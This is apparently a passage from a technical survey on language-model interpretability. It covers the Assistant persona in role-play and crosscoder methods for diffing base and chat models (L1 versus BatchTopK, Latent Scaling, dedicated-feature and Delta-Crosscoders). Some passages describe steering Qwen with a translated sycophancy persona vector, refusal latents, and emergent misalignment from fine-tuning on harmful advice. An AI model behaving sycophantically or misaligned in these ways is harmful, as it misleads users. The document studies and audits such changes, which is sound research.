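The study also steered Gemma with 50 random directions at each layer. Many changed the text in some consistent way, but none made a character behave like the Assistant, so the Assistant-related effects are unlikely to come from simply disturbing the model.

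The comparison between role-play and stories is less controlled, because a role-play character answers the user and a story character usually doesn't. One latent that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in more than 99% of samples for the Assistant and all four roles. It might represent how to answer an upset person rather than anything specific to the Assistant, especially since the user messages in the study were designed to express emotion.

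A latent for being an artificial system or language model was active in at least 47% of samples for every role, including the janitor and the dog. This is better evidence that part of the Assistant remains when the model plays other roles. But the study didn't compare these models with their base versions, so it cannot show whether post-training created the shared part.

### Could a strongly favoured character explain the results?

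A defender of the view that the Assistant is one character among many could reply that it has no special function and is just the character the model assigns the highest probability. Post-training uses the Assistant far more than any other character, so the model might still assign it some probability even after a user prompts it to play a pirate.

Bayes' rule shows how this could produce G.'s authorship results:

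P(character | text) ∝ P(character) × P(text | character).

Suppose that, after a prompt saying it is a pirate, the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the pirate, 0.39 to the Assistant and 0.01 to the dragon. It then processes a summary written by the dragon. The pirate is half as likely as the dragon to produce this text, and the Assistant is a hundredth as likely. Multiplying each character's starting probability by its relative likelihood gives 0.30 for the pirate, 0.0039 for the Assistant and 0.01 for the dragon, so the pirate receives about 96% of the total. The dragon fits the text best, but its starting probability was too low for it to overtake the pirate. The Assistant was the main alternative before the summary only because its starting probability was the second-highest.

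G. also proposes a Bayesian explanation, but gives a different reason for the Assistant's importance. If a role prompt shifts the model away from its default state, the model may be able to recover the Assistant by undoing the shift, but it has no similar way to recover a character such as a dragon. G. hasn't tested this. Researchers could just as easily describe every character as a shift from a pirate, so geometry alone doesn't make the Assistant special.

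A strong preference for the Assistant could also explain why entropy is lowest in that role, since the model has had the most practice with it. *The Assistant in Disguise* suggests that some of the Assistant's traits may persist in role-play simply because the new role gives the model no reason to change them. For example, nothing in the prompt "you are a dog" implies that the model should stop comforting people.

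The model's ability to detect words inserted into its answer is harder to explain this way, because expecting one character doesn't by itself give a model a record of what it intended to write. The model might have this ability in any role, though, and repeating the test while prompting it to play a pirate would help show whether it does.

The coin-flip result is the hardest for this reply to explain. Even if the model expects the user to resemble the Assistant, a fair coin's result shouldn't depend on what the speaker wants. The model would have to expect the speaker to misreport the result, or let the Assistant's preferences influence events outside the Assistant's turns. The second possibility keeps the Assistant as a character but gives up the idea that its preferences affect only what it says. Marks and colleagues don't insist on that limit, and they leave open how much of a chat model's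 behaviour the Assistant character explains.

Nguyen suggests training models to have other characters and testing whether the coin-flip bias follows the new character's preferences. Researchers could repeat G.'s authorship test on the same models. If a pirate character became the new reference after thorough training, the Assistant's special status would come from being the character that post-training reinforced.

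## Crosscoders and latents found only in the chat model

A crosscoder, the two-model version of a sparse autoencoder, can detect changes that persona vectors and the Assistant Axis would miss. It learns one dictionary of concepts for the base and chat models, along with how strongly each model represents each concept. Concepts that seem to belong only to the chat model may be ones that post-training added. Researchers call this comparison model diffing, after the programming tools that list changes between two versions of a file.

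### One code, two decoders

To train a crosscoder, researchers run the same text through the base model and the chat model and record the residual stream at the same layer of each. Every token gives a pair of activations, h_base and h_chat. The crosscoder's encoder turns this pair into a single list of latent strengths, and two decoders reconstruct the two activations from that list.

The strength of latent j at a token is

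f_j = ReLU(u_j·h_base + w_j·h_chat + k_j),

where u_j and w_j are learned vectors, k_j is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Both activations enter the same sum, so a latent has only one strength per token, which applies to both models. The reconstructions are

ĥ_base = k_base + Σ f_j b_j and ĥ_chat = k_chat + Σ f_j c_j.

Here b_j is the latent's decoder vector for the base model and c_j is its decoder vector for the chat model. If a latent stands for apologies, b_j represents apologies in the base model and c_j represents them in the chat model. The two vectors can differ in direction and length.

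Training minimises

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + μ Σ f_j (‖b_j‖ + ‖c_j‖).

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is a sparsity penalty with weight μ, usually called an L1 penalty. Every active latent adds to this penalty, so training keeps most latents at zero. The penalty multiplies each strength by the lengths of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise reduce it by making the strengths tiny and the vectors very long.

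Adding the two lengths separately pushes weak decoder vectors to zero much harder than penalizing the length of both vectors joined into one. Suppose c_j has length 2 and b_j has length 0.1. Removing b_j lowers the sum of the lengths by 0.1, from 2.1 to 2, but it lowers the joined length, √(2² + 0.1²), by only about 0.0025. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that latents exclusive to one model don't appear at all when the penalty treats the two vectors as one. At least part of the separation between shared and exclusive latents therefore depends on the choice of penalty.

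Researchers sort the latents by their relative norm difference,

Δ_j = ½ · (1 + (‖c_j‖ − ‖b_j‖) / max(‖c_j‖, ‖b_j‖)).

| Length of chat vector | Length of base vector | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |

Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, so its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector. They call it base-only if Δ is at most 0.1 and shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6. These labels depend only on the vectors' lengths, so a latent whose two vectors have equal length but point in opposite directions has a Δ of 0.5 and counts as shared.

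### From Claude to Gemma

Anthropic introduced crosscoders in an October 2024 research note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024). The researchers first used them to follow concepts through the layers of a single model, then to compare two models. For the comparison, they trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear clusters. Most were shared by both models, and each model had between four and five thousand of its own.

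The two decoder vectors of a shared latent nearly always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand latents their similarity was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the chat model uses an old concept in a new way. They presented these results as preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the model-specific latents.

Outsiders cannot inspect Claude's activations, but later in 2024 Kissane and colleagues released an open replication on Gemma 2 2B, a small model whose base and chat versions are both public. Their crosscoder had 16,384 latents, of which 265 were chat-only and 98 base-only.

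Anthropic's researchers then investigated why the exclusive latents were so hard to interpret. In their crosscoders, these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to texts with no obvious connection. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty for two decoder vectors, but it also reduces the error in two models. If the reduction in error outweighs the penalty, sharing the latent doubles the net benefit. When the dictionary is too small for every concept, an exclusive latent can compete with shared ones only by covering several concepts at once.

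They tested this explanation on simulated activations whose true concepts they knew. Exclusive latents were more active than shared ones when there were 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, but not when there were 4,096 latents for 450 concepts. Dictionaries for real language models almost certainly resemble the first case, with few latents per concept. As a remedy, the team set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents, forced each to use the same decoder vector for both models, and cut their sparsity penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. These latents absorbed much of what the models have in common, and most of the remaining exclusive latents became interpretable.

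Even with the remedy, Anthropic's crosscoders had almost the same number of exclusive latents for each model, often active on similar texts. This is puzzling because there is no obvious reason why post-training would remove as many concepts as it adds. The Gemma replication does not show this symmetry, with 265 exclusive latents for one model and 98 for the other. In another simulation, the team gave both models the same concepts but made some of them active on different occasions in each. The crosscoder represented these concepts as equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models. If something similar happens with real models, many "exclusive" latents stand for concepts that both models have.

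### How a shared concept can look new

A concept that only the chat model represents should end up with a base decoder vector of length zero, because a nonzero vector would not help reconstruct the base model's activations. Minder and colleagues point out that the L1 penalty can also produce a zero vector for a concept that is present in the base model, and they describe two ways this happens.

In complete shrinkage, the base model represents the concept too weakly for its decoder vector to be worth the penalty. Take a single latent with strength 1, and suppose that the concept has size s in a model's activation. If the decoder vector points the right way and has length x, the part of the loss that depends on x is

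(s − x)² + μx.

This is smallest at x = s − μ/2, or at x = 0 if s is less than μ/2. Suppose μ is 1.2 and the concept has size 2 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model. The chat vector then gets length 1.4 and the base vector gets length 0, so Δ is 1 and the latent counts as chat-only. But the base model also represents the concept, at a quarter of the chat model's strength, and post-training only amplified it. The base model's 0.5 is left in its reconstruction error.

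Latent decoupling splits one concept between two latents. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same way and on the same texts. The crosscoder can use one shared latent with strength 3 and two decoder vectors of length 1, which gives a sparsity penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 before multiplying by μ. It can also use a chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with strength 3, which gives a penalty of 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6. The reconstructions are identical too, so the loss does not favor the shared latent.

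Decoupling can even reduce the number of latents needed when the two models use a concept on overlapping sets of texts. Suppose both models represent refusal when a character in a dialogue turns down a request, but only the chat model does so when a user asks for something harmful, and only the base model does so in legal documents. An accurate dictionary would need three latents, one each for dialogues, harmful requests and legal documents. The L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with two, a "chat-only" latent for dialogues and harmful requests and a "base-only" latent for dialogues and legal documents. The chat-only label would then be wrong for every dialogue, since the base model represents refusal there too.

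Minder and colleagues found direct signs of such splitting in a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. In 109 pairs, the chat vector of a chat-only latent and the base vector of a base-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs were active mainly on different texts, and some were almost never active together, which suggests that the two models represent the same concept in the same way but use it in different contexts. Other pairs overlapped substantially. The 109 pairs involve only about 3% of the chat-only latents, but decoupling doesn't require a near-identical base-only latent, since several base latents together can also do the reconstruction.

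### Latent Scaling

To detect false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It measures how much of a latent's chat vector is present in the base model's activations at the tokens where the latent is active. Let f_i be the latent's strength at token i, c its chat vector and y_i the activation to be explained. The test finds the number β that minimises

Σ ‖β f_i c − y_i‖²,

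where the sum runs over tokens. Multiplied out, this is

β² ‖c‖² Σ f_i² − 2β Σ f_i (c·y_i) + Σ ‖y_i‖².

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = Σ f_i (c·y_i) / (‖c‖² Σ f_i²).

The calculation gives β_base from the base model's activations and β_chat from the chat model's, and ν is the ratio β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the direction is absent from the base model at those tokens, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

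For example, suppose c has length 1 and the latent has strengths 2, 1 and 0 at three tokens. If the chat model's activations project onto c at 2, 1 and 0, β_chat is (4 + 1)/5 = 1. If the base model's activations project at 1, 0.5 and 4, β_base is (2 + 0.5 + 0)/5 = 0.5, so ν is 0.5. The base model's projection of 4 at the last token doesn't affect ν because the latent is inactive there.

The ratio alone cannot distinguish shrinkage from decoupling, so Minder and colleagues also apply the formula to separate parts of the activations:

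- **Error ratio.** Here y_i is what remains of the activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. A high ratio indicates shrinkage, because the concept is still there and no latent accounts for it. In the shrinkage example above, the ratio is 0.5/2 = 0.25.
- **Reconstruction ratio.** Here y_i is the crosscoder's own reconstruction of the activation. A high ratio indicates decoupling, because other latents have already supplied the concept. When a concept splits exactly in two, as in the example with strength 3, the ratio is 1.

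A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The cutoffs are above zero because the directions for unrelated concepts overlap a little in a crowded space. The exact cutoffs are a matter of judgement, and a latent with a weak counterpart in the base model can still pass.

### A budget in place of a penalty

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active on a typical token. One used the L1 penalty and the other used BatchTopK, which directly limits the number of active latents. In a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK ranks all the latent activations by their strength times the sum of the latent's decoder lengths, keeps the top 100n and sets the rest to zero. This leaves an average of 100 active latents per token, but a complicated token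 can have more and a simple one fewer.

A budget should reduce both problems. It doesn't directly penalize the length of a decoder vector, so a weak base vector remains as long as it helps the reconstruction. It also discourages splitting. In the example with strength 3, the shared latent takes up one place in the budget at each token, while the split pair takes up two.

The difference in results was large. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only and 1,437 base-only latents, whereas BatchTopK produced 134 and 5. Among the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents, 2,132 had a ratio above 0.6 in the Latent Scaling test, so two thirds were false even by this generous standard. Only one of the 134 BatchTopK latents was. Minder and colleagues ran the same comparison on other pairs of models:

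| Models compared | L1: exclusive latents (share false) | BatchTopK: exclusive latents (share false) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 (67.1%) | 134 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 (49.5%) | 97 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 (58.1%) | 17 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 (95.5%) | 0 |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 (98.3%) | 0 |

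The last two rows are weaker evidence for BatchTopK than the others, because it found no exclusive latents there and so had none that could be false. The zeros also don't show that the extra training changed nothing. In the medical comparison, 13 BatchTopK latents had both ratios below 0.2 but missed the cutoff for Δ.

Minder and colleagues found a similar result with Gemma's base and chat models. They compared the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder with the same number of BatchTopK latents, taking those with the highest Δ. Only 13 of the L1 latents had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 301 of the BatchTopK latents. Only 134 BatchTopK latents reached the Δ of 0.9 needed to be labelled chat-only, so more than half of the 301 fell below it. BatchTopK therefore labels far fewer latents as chat-only than L1 does, but finds more that are specific to the chat model. Its Δ also agrees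 well with both ratios, with absolute correlations of 0.73 and 0.87, whereas ranking L1 latents by Δ gives a very different order from ranking them by Latent Scaling.

The test also found problems in the crosscoder from Kissane and colleagues, so they were not specific to one training run. Of its 265 chat-only latents, 17.7% had reconstruction ratios within the middle 95% of the ratios for shared latents, and shrinkage was worse than in Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder. Some of the chat-only latents were still clearly distinct from the shared ones.

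These three crosscoders were trained on activations from the same layer of the same two models, but their shares of chat-only latents were 4.3%, 1.6% and 0.2%. Some of that variation comes from differences in dictionary size and training text. For instance, Kissane and colleagues did not use Gemma's chat template, whose marker tokens activate many chat-only latents. The shares vary too much for a count of chat-only latents to measure how many concepts post-training added.

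The lowest figure may be too low, because BatchTopK favours shared latents, for much the same reason that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give for the L1 version. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it beats a chat-only latent that reduces the chat model's error by 1.0. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by giving each model its own budget. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only latents, but decoupling also increased, and the number that passed the tests did not rise. The bias hides some real differences, but it also seems to help keep out false ones.

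Post-training may also have changed the directions of some shared latents. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two decoder vectors, but in the BatchTopK crosscoder only 61% did. If post-training rotated a direction without changing its length, Δ would stay at 0.5 and a search for chat-only latents would miss the change.

### Reserving latents for one model

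If ordinary crosscoders favour shared latents, one solution is to reserve part of the dictionary for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, call this design a dedicated-feature crosscoder. It divides the latents before training into a set for model A, a set for model B and a shared set S. The loss is

‖h_A − Σ_(A and S) f_j a_j‖² + ‖h_B − Σ_(B and S) f_j b_j‖²,

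plus a small term that revives latents which have stopped being active. Here a_j and b_j are the decoder vectors for the two models. Latents in the first set play no part in reconstructing model B, so their decoder vectors for B are exactly zero and training never pushes them towards being shared.

The researchers wanted to compare models with different architectures, where large differences are likely. In an ordinary crosscoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, no latent was fully exclusive to either model. Even among the 500 latents most specific to Llama, the Qwen vector was typically about an eighth as long as the Llama vector.

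Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested their dedicated-feature crosscoder on simulated activations with 2,048 concepts, of which 51 belonged only to model A and 51 only to model B. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts, but it generally also produced more false positives. Some of its reserved latents matched no concept, and others stood for concepts that both models had. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety audits, in which missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one. The trade is less attractive for anyone who wants to know what post-training created, because a false positive is a wrong answer to that question.

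Real models have no list of true concepts to check against, so the researchers devised an exclusivity score. Without using the crosscoder, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, then used it to translate a latent's decoder vector. They steered the first model with the original vector and the second with the translation. A judge model rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. Latents from the reserved sets scored 5 more often than the most lopsided latents of an ordinary crosscoder, many of which scored 1. A high score could also mean that the translation failed, because the map minimises average error and may handle rare directions badly even when both models have them.

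Jiralerspong and Bricken used the shared latents to translate persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination from Llama to Qwen. For each persona vector, they found the shared latents whose Llama vectors were most similar to it, then averaged those latents' Qwen vectors, giving closer matches more weight. Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy vector made it sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. The sycophantic disposition can therefore be assembled from concepts that two separately trained models share. None of the dictionary's 131,072 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the three persona vectors, so a search for a single "sycophancy latent" could find nothing even in a model with a working sycophancy direction.

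A different design is meant for small changes. Suppose fine-tuning moves an activation from (5, 2) to (5, 2.3). The squared length of the new activation is about 30, and the change contributes only 0.3² = 0.09 to the error if the crosscoder ignores it. A reconstruction loss hardly registers this, even if the change makes a large difference to behaviour. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a loss on the difference itself,

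‖(h_tuned − h_base) − Σ f_j (c_j − b_j)‖²,

where the sum leaves out the latents designated as shared and c_j is now the decoder vector for the fine-tuned model. In the example, the target of this loss is (0, 0.3), so the small change is all there is to explain. Because the shared latents are left out, the other latents have to account for it.

The Delta-Crosscoder designates 20% of its latents as shared and allows more activations among them than among the other 80%. To bring out the differences between the base and fine-tuned models, Kassem and colleagues had each model answer half of a set of 200,000 general prompts, then ran every prompt and answer through both models. These texts made up about a tenth of the training tokens. The method is designed for narrow fine-tuning, such as training on false facts or harmful advice, and they report that it found latents that control the resulting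 behaviour in ten fine-tuned models.

### Is a chat-only latent new?

A dedicated-feature crosscoder reserves some latents for the chat model by fixing their base decoder vectors at zero. These latents have a Δ of 1 whatever the two models are like, so the value is not evidence that a concept is new. Even a crosscoder trained on two identical copies of a model would have latents reserved for each copy. The Delta-Crosscoder has a related limitation. If a concept has strength 2 in the base model and 5 after fine-tuning, the difference is 3 along a direction that already existed. A latent that captures this difference identifies a real change, but not a new representation.

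Latents that pass Latent Scaling provide better evidence, because the test checks for them in the base model's activations. But it considers only tokens where the latent is active. In a simplified case where a concept is either fully present or absent, Minder and colleagues show that β equals the concept's strength multiplied by the probability that it is present when the latent is active. Suppose a base model represents refusal whenever a character in a novel turns down a request, but never when a user asks for something harmful. If the chat model uses the same direction for harmful requests, a latent that is active only on those requests will have a ratio near zero and pass the test as chat-specific. But the direction would have come from pretraining, and post-training would only have changed when the model uses it.

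Minder and colleagues acknowledge as a significant limitation that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept the chat model learned from an old one that is now active in new places. Even an ideal crosscoder, in their account, would represent a partly shared concept using one chat-only latent whose direction is the same in both models. The definition of "chat-specific" thus covers both creating a representation and changing when one is active. It may also cover the third thing post-training might do, which is to combine old representations in a new way.

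Testing whether the direction of a chat-specific latent already had a meaning in the base model would require running the base model on other texts. Researchers could use a large, varied collection and look for passages where the base model's activations have a large component along the latent's chat vector. If those passages shared a theme related to the latent's meaning in the chat model, the direction would have been meaningful before post-training and then gained a new use. Repeating the search with random vectors would show how often such a theme appears by chance.

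Steering the base model is a useful second check, and Kassem and colleagues include it in their evaluation to test whether a latent corresponds to an ability the base model already had. They cite work by Wang and colleagues on emergent misalignment, in which the directions that controlled the behaviour existed before fine-tuning but became reliably active only after it. As with refusal directions, steering alone would not establish whether a latent is new. There would be strong evidence that it is new if the base model's activations never moved along its vector on any text and adding the vector produced nothing recognisable.

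## What chat-only latents contain and how much behaviour they explain

Minder and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It has 134 chat-only latents, and nearly all of them passed the checks for artefacts, so they are good candidates for concepts that post-training added to this model. Researchers can infer what the latents represent from the texts that activate them, and estimate how much behaviour they explain by copying them into the base model's activations.

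### What the latents respond to

One latent is active on questions about personal experiences, emotions and preferences, especially Gemma's own. Its activation reaches 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?" Both questions are about fear, so the difference comes mostly from who the question is about. Another latent is active when the user states something false.

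Several latents concern refusal, each with a different trigger. One activates on requests for harmful instructions. Another activates on unethical remarks based on stereotypes. Its activation reaches 47.9 when a user says they dislike French people, but stays at 0 when a user asks how to build a bomb. A refusal direction computed by subtracting averages would blend such latents, which may be one reason researchers disagree about whether refusal depends on a single direction.

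Other latents respond to jokes, to requests for a summary, rewrite or detailed answer, and to the length a user asks for. Some respond to missing information in the user's message, or to questions at the edge of the model's knowledge. An assistant has to detect all of these things in a request, but none of the examples is a character trait such as patience or warmth. Traits may be spread over many latents. In a crosscoder for two other models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found no single latent whose direction was close to a persona vector.

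The meanings given here are interpretations of the texts that activate each latent most. To check interpretations of many latents, the team had a language model describe each one from examples, then measured how well the description picked out other texts that activate it. In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latents with the worst artefacts were much harder to describe. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, chat-specific latents were about as easy to describe as the others, so a clear meaning is not evidence that a latent is specific to the chat model.

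### Patching latents into the base model's activations

A latent can have a clear meaning and still have little effect on what a model writes. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues ran the same conversation through both models, took the base model's activation at the middle layer and added the contributions of a chosen set S of latents:

h_S = h_base + Σ_(j in S) f_j c_j.

Here f_j is the latent's strength and c_j is its decoder vector for the chat model. The team then replaced the chat model's own activation with h_S and ran the chat model's remaining layers. The resulting hybrid uses the base model's computation up to the middle layer and the chat model's after it.

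They compared the hybrid's predictions with those of the real chat model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_v log(p_v / q_v),

where p_v and q_v are the probabilities that the hybrid and the chat model give to token v. The divergence is zero when the two agree completely. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A hybrid that gives 0.5 to each has a divergence of 0.51. If adding latents moves the hybrid to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence falls to 0.15. The probabilities have moved half of the way to the chat model's, but the divergence has fallen by 70%. A percentage of the divergence is therefore not the same as a percentage of behaviour.

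The team used 512 conversations, with user requests from an existing dataset and responses written by the chat model. They measured the gap to close using the hybrid with no added latents. Replacing the base model's contributions with the chat model's for every latent removed 59% of that gap over full responses and 78% over the second to tenth tokens (the reason for this range is explained below). The L1 crosscoder did almost equally well, so the two crosscoders differ mainly in how they divide the information among latents.

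The gap was more than three times as large over those first tokens as over full responses. This makes sense because the chat model wrote the responses, and once a response has opened with an apology or a numbered list, even a base model can predict fairly well how it will continue.

Δ measures how much longer a latent's chat vector is than its base vector. To test whether the most chat-specific latents matter most, the team took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ and split them in half by Δ. Over the first nine tokens measured, the higher half removed 50% of the gap and the lower half removed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by Latent Scaling separated useful latents from useless ones, but ranking by Δ did not.

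Only 134 of the 1,588 latents in the chat-specific half meet the definition of chat-only. Most of the others also have a base vector of appreciable length, so some of the 50% probably comes from concepts that the base model already represented and post-training strengthened.

The experiment also doesn't measure what post-training changed in the later layers, because the hybrid already uses the chat model's later layers before anyone adds a latent. The 59% and 78% are therefore shares of the difference present at the middle layer, not of the whole difference between a base model and a chat model.

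### What the dictionary leaves out

A crosscoder never reconstructs an activation perfectly. To see how much the reconstruction error matters, the team built a hybrid by adding the crosscoder's error for the chat model to its reconstruction of the base activation. Over full responses, this hybrid closed slightly more of the gap than the one built with all the latents. Each closed about 60%, so their shares overlap and can't be added up. Over the first nine tokens measured, the error closed less than half as much of the gap as the latents did.

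The latents therefore capture how a response opens better than how it continues. This may be because a sparse dictionary works best for concepts that are strong at a few tokens. A manner that affects every token slightly, as politeness might, could end up in the dictionary's reconstruction error because it is never strong enough at any one token to be represented by the limited number of active latents. If so, a search for chat-only latents would tend to miss changes in character. Projecting the error onto persona vectors would be a simple check.

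### Template tokens

About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, which separate the user's turns from the Assistant's. To test how much these tokens matter, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's full activation at every template token and the base model's activation everywhere else. The remaining divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the first nine tokens measured. This matches or slightly improves on the result for the 1,588 most chat-specific latents, although the intervention uses the chat model's activations at only a handful of tokens.

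A fair comparison had to exclude the first token of each response. The model predicts that token at the last marker before the response, where the hybrid has the chat model's exact activation, so the divergence there would be almost zero whatever the markers normally do.

The markers between a request and its answer come after the user's message, so a chat model can use them to collect information about the request and settle what kind of answer to give. Minder and colleagues cite a study by Leong and colleagues in which refusal relied on information gathered in this way. The finding also fits the idea that post-training makes the Assistant active at the start of each assistant turn, since the markers are the most reliable sign that one is beginning. But the copied activations contain everything the chat model represents at those positions, including the topic of the question, so the experiment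 can't show how much of the effect comes from the Assistant's character.

Template tokens also make it easier for a latent to look new, because they are rare or absent in ordinary web text. The base model may have no comparable activation at those positions even if it represents the same concept elsewhere.

### New concept or new trigger?

A chat-only latent may represent a new concept or, as Minder and colleagues concede, an old one with a new trigger. Either could be true of the latent for "When were you scared?" Pretraining text contains many interviews in which someone asks a person about their fears, and a base model may represent that situation with the same direction. Post-training would then have attached the direction to questions addressed to the chat model. Alternatively, the latent may represent something narrower, such as a question that assumes experiences an AI might not have,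 which the base model may not have represented.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the team found no chat-only latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to any latent that was shared or leaned towards the base model. They present this as evidence against latent decoupling, but it also counts against the simplest version of the first history, in which an old concept only gained a new trigger. If that had happened, the dictionary might contain two latents with nearly the same direction, one for the old use and one for the new. The evidence isn't decisive, because several latents together could cover the old use, or the old use could be too rare in the training texts to get a latent at all.

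A more direct test would be to run the base model on interviews with humans and check whether its activations move along the latent's chat vector.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Several 2026 studies use crosscoders to separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. They cover mathematical reasoning, tool use and general preference data. None measures persona, but they offer evidence about which kinds of training tend to create new representations.

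Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two versions of each of two Qwen base models on the same mathematical data. They trained one version by supervised fine-tuning on a teacher model's worked solutions, and the other by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct final answers. They then tested the trained models on mathematics and other subjects. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

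| Model and test | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics (MATH500) | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, science questions (SciQ) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (MATH500) | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |

Both methods greatly improved mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning did serious damage elsewhere.

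The team compared all three models at once by training a single crosscoder with one shared code and three decoders, because latents with the same number in two separate crosscoders are unrelated. They scored each latent for each model by dividing the size of that model's decoder vector by the total size for all three. If the sizes are 0.2 for the base model, 1.6 for the supervised fine-tuning model and 0.2 for the reinforcement learning model, the scores are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the latent belongs mostly to the supervised fine-tuning model.

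Supervised fine-tuning produced many latents that were mostly specific to the fine-tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced far fewer. Crosscoders for pairs of models also showed that supervised fine-tuning left some latents useful only to the base model, so it may have removed old concepts while adding new ones. The contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also appeared in a Llama model.

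These crosscoders used the L1 penalty, which produced mostly false chat-only latents in Gemma, so the number of new latents is unreliable. The contrast between the two training methods is more believable because both crosscoders had the same flaw, though false latents might be more common when training changes a model more. The fine-tuned models had also lost considerable general ability, so some of their exclusive latents may reflect damage rather than new skills.

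Shi and colleagues then looked for latents that explain why reinforcement learning on mathematics helped with other subjects. They selected questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. On these questions, 50 latents in the smaller Qwen and 16 in the larger were more active in the trained model across all five non-mathematical tests. Switching these latents off made the trained models fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions, and turning them up in the base models corrected 12.5% to 55.6%. They conclude that the base model already has the knowledge but the right circuitry is inactive.

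This conclusion fits the idea that reinforcement learning changes when a model uses old mechanisms, but the experiment's design makes such a result more likely. On the selected questions, the base model starts with every answer wrong and the trained model with every answer right, so any disturbance can only raise the base model's score and lower the trained model's. Random guessing on a four-option question would be right 25% of the time. The larger gains are well above that, but the two smallest, 12.5% and 14.3%, are below it. Turning up random latents by the same amount would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen latents.

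### Distillation from a teacher

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always add latents. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied a method in which a student model writes its own solutions and a stronger teacher model scores every token. The study used BatchTopK crosscoders covering the student before training, the student after training and the teacher.

They also addressed part of the problem of new triggers. An ordinary crosscoder gives each latent a single strength for all the models, so it can't show which of them is using the latent on a given text. Feeding in one model's activations alone doesn't work well when the models are very similar. Suppose a latent's encoder has one weight for each of two versions of the student. If both activations are always about 1, weights of 3 and 1 give about the same total as weights of 2 and 2, so training doesn't favour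 either pair. The first version alone would then give a strength of about 3 or 2, depending on which pair training happened to produce.

The solution, called the swap readout, puts the same student's activation in both student slots and leaves the teacher's activation in place. Only the sum of the two weights then matters, and training does determine that sum. Repeating this on the same text with the student before and after training shows which latents turn on, turn off or change.

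The student was a small reasoning model, and the team tried three teachers. The trained student had no latents of its own. Across 3 million tokens, no latent that was active at least ten times in one version of the student was missing from the other, and the activation frequency of more than 98% of the frequently used latents changed by less than 20%. Two of the teachers had 42 and 30 latents that were mostly specific to them, and the student acquired none of these.

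With one teacher, the largest changes were in latents for words that steer a chain of reasoning. The student already had these latents, and training changed when it used them to express hesitation. A latent for "Wait" was active 35% less often in the student after training and 34% less often in the teacher. A latent for "maybe" and "perhaps" was active 42% more often in the student and 52% more often in the teacher.

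Developers often begin this kind of training with a warm-up, a round of supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by the teacher. In a test with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, the warm-up changed how often the student used existing latents but added no new ones, although the findings of Shi and colleagues might suggest that it would. It especially affected latents for the conversation format, such as turn boundaries and instructions about the form of the answer, and latents for the style of reasoning and mathematical notation.

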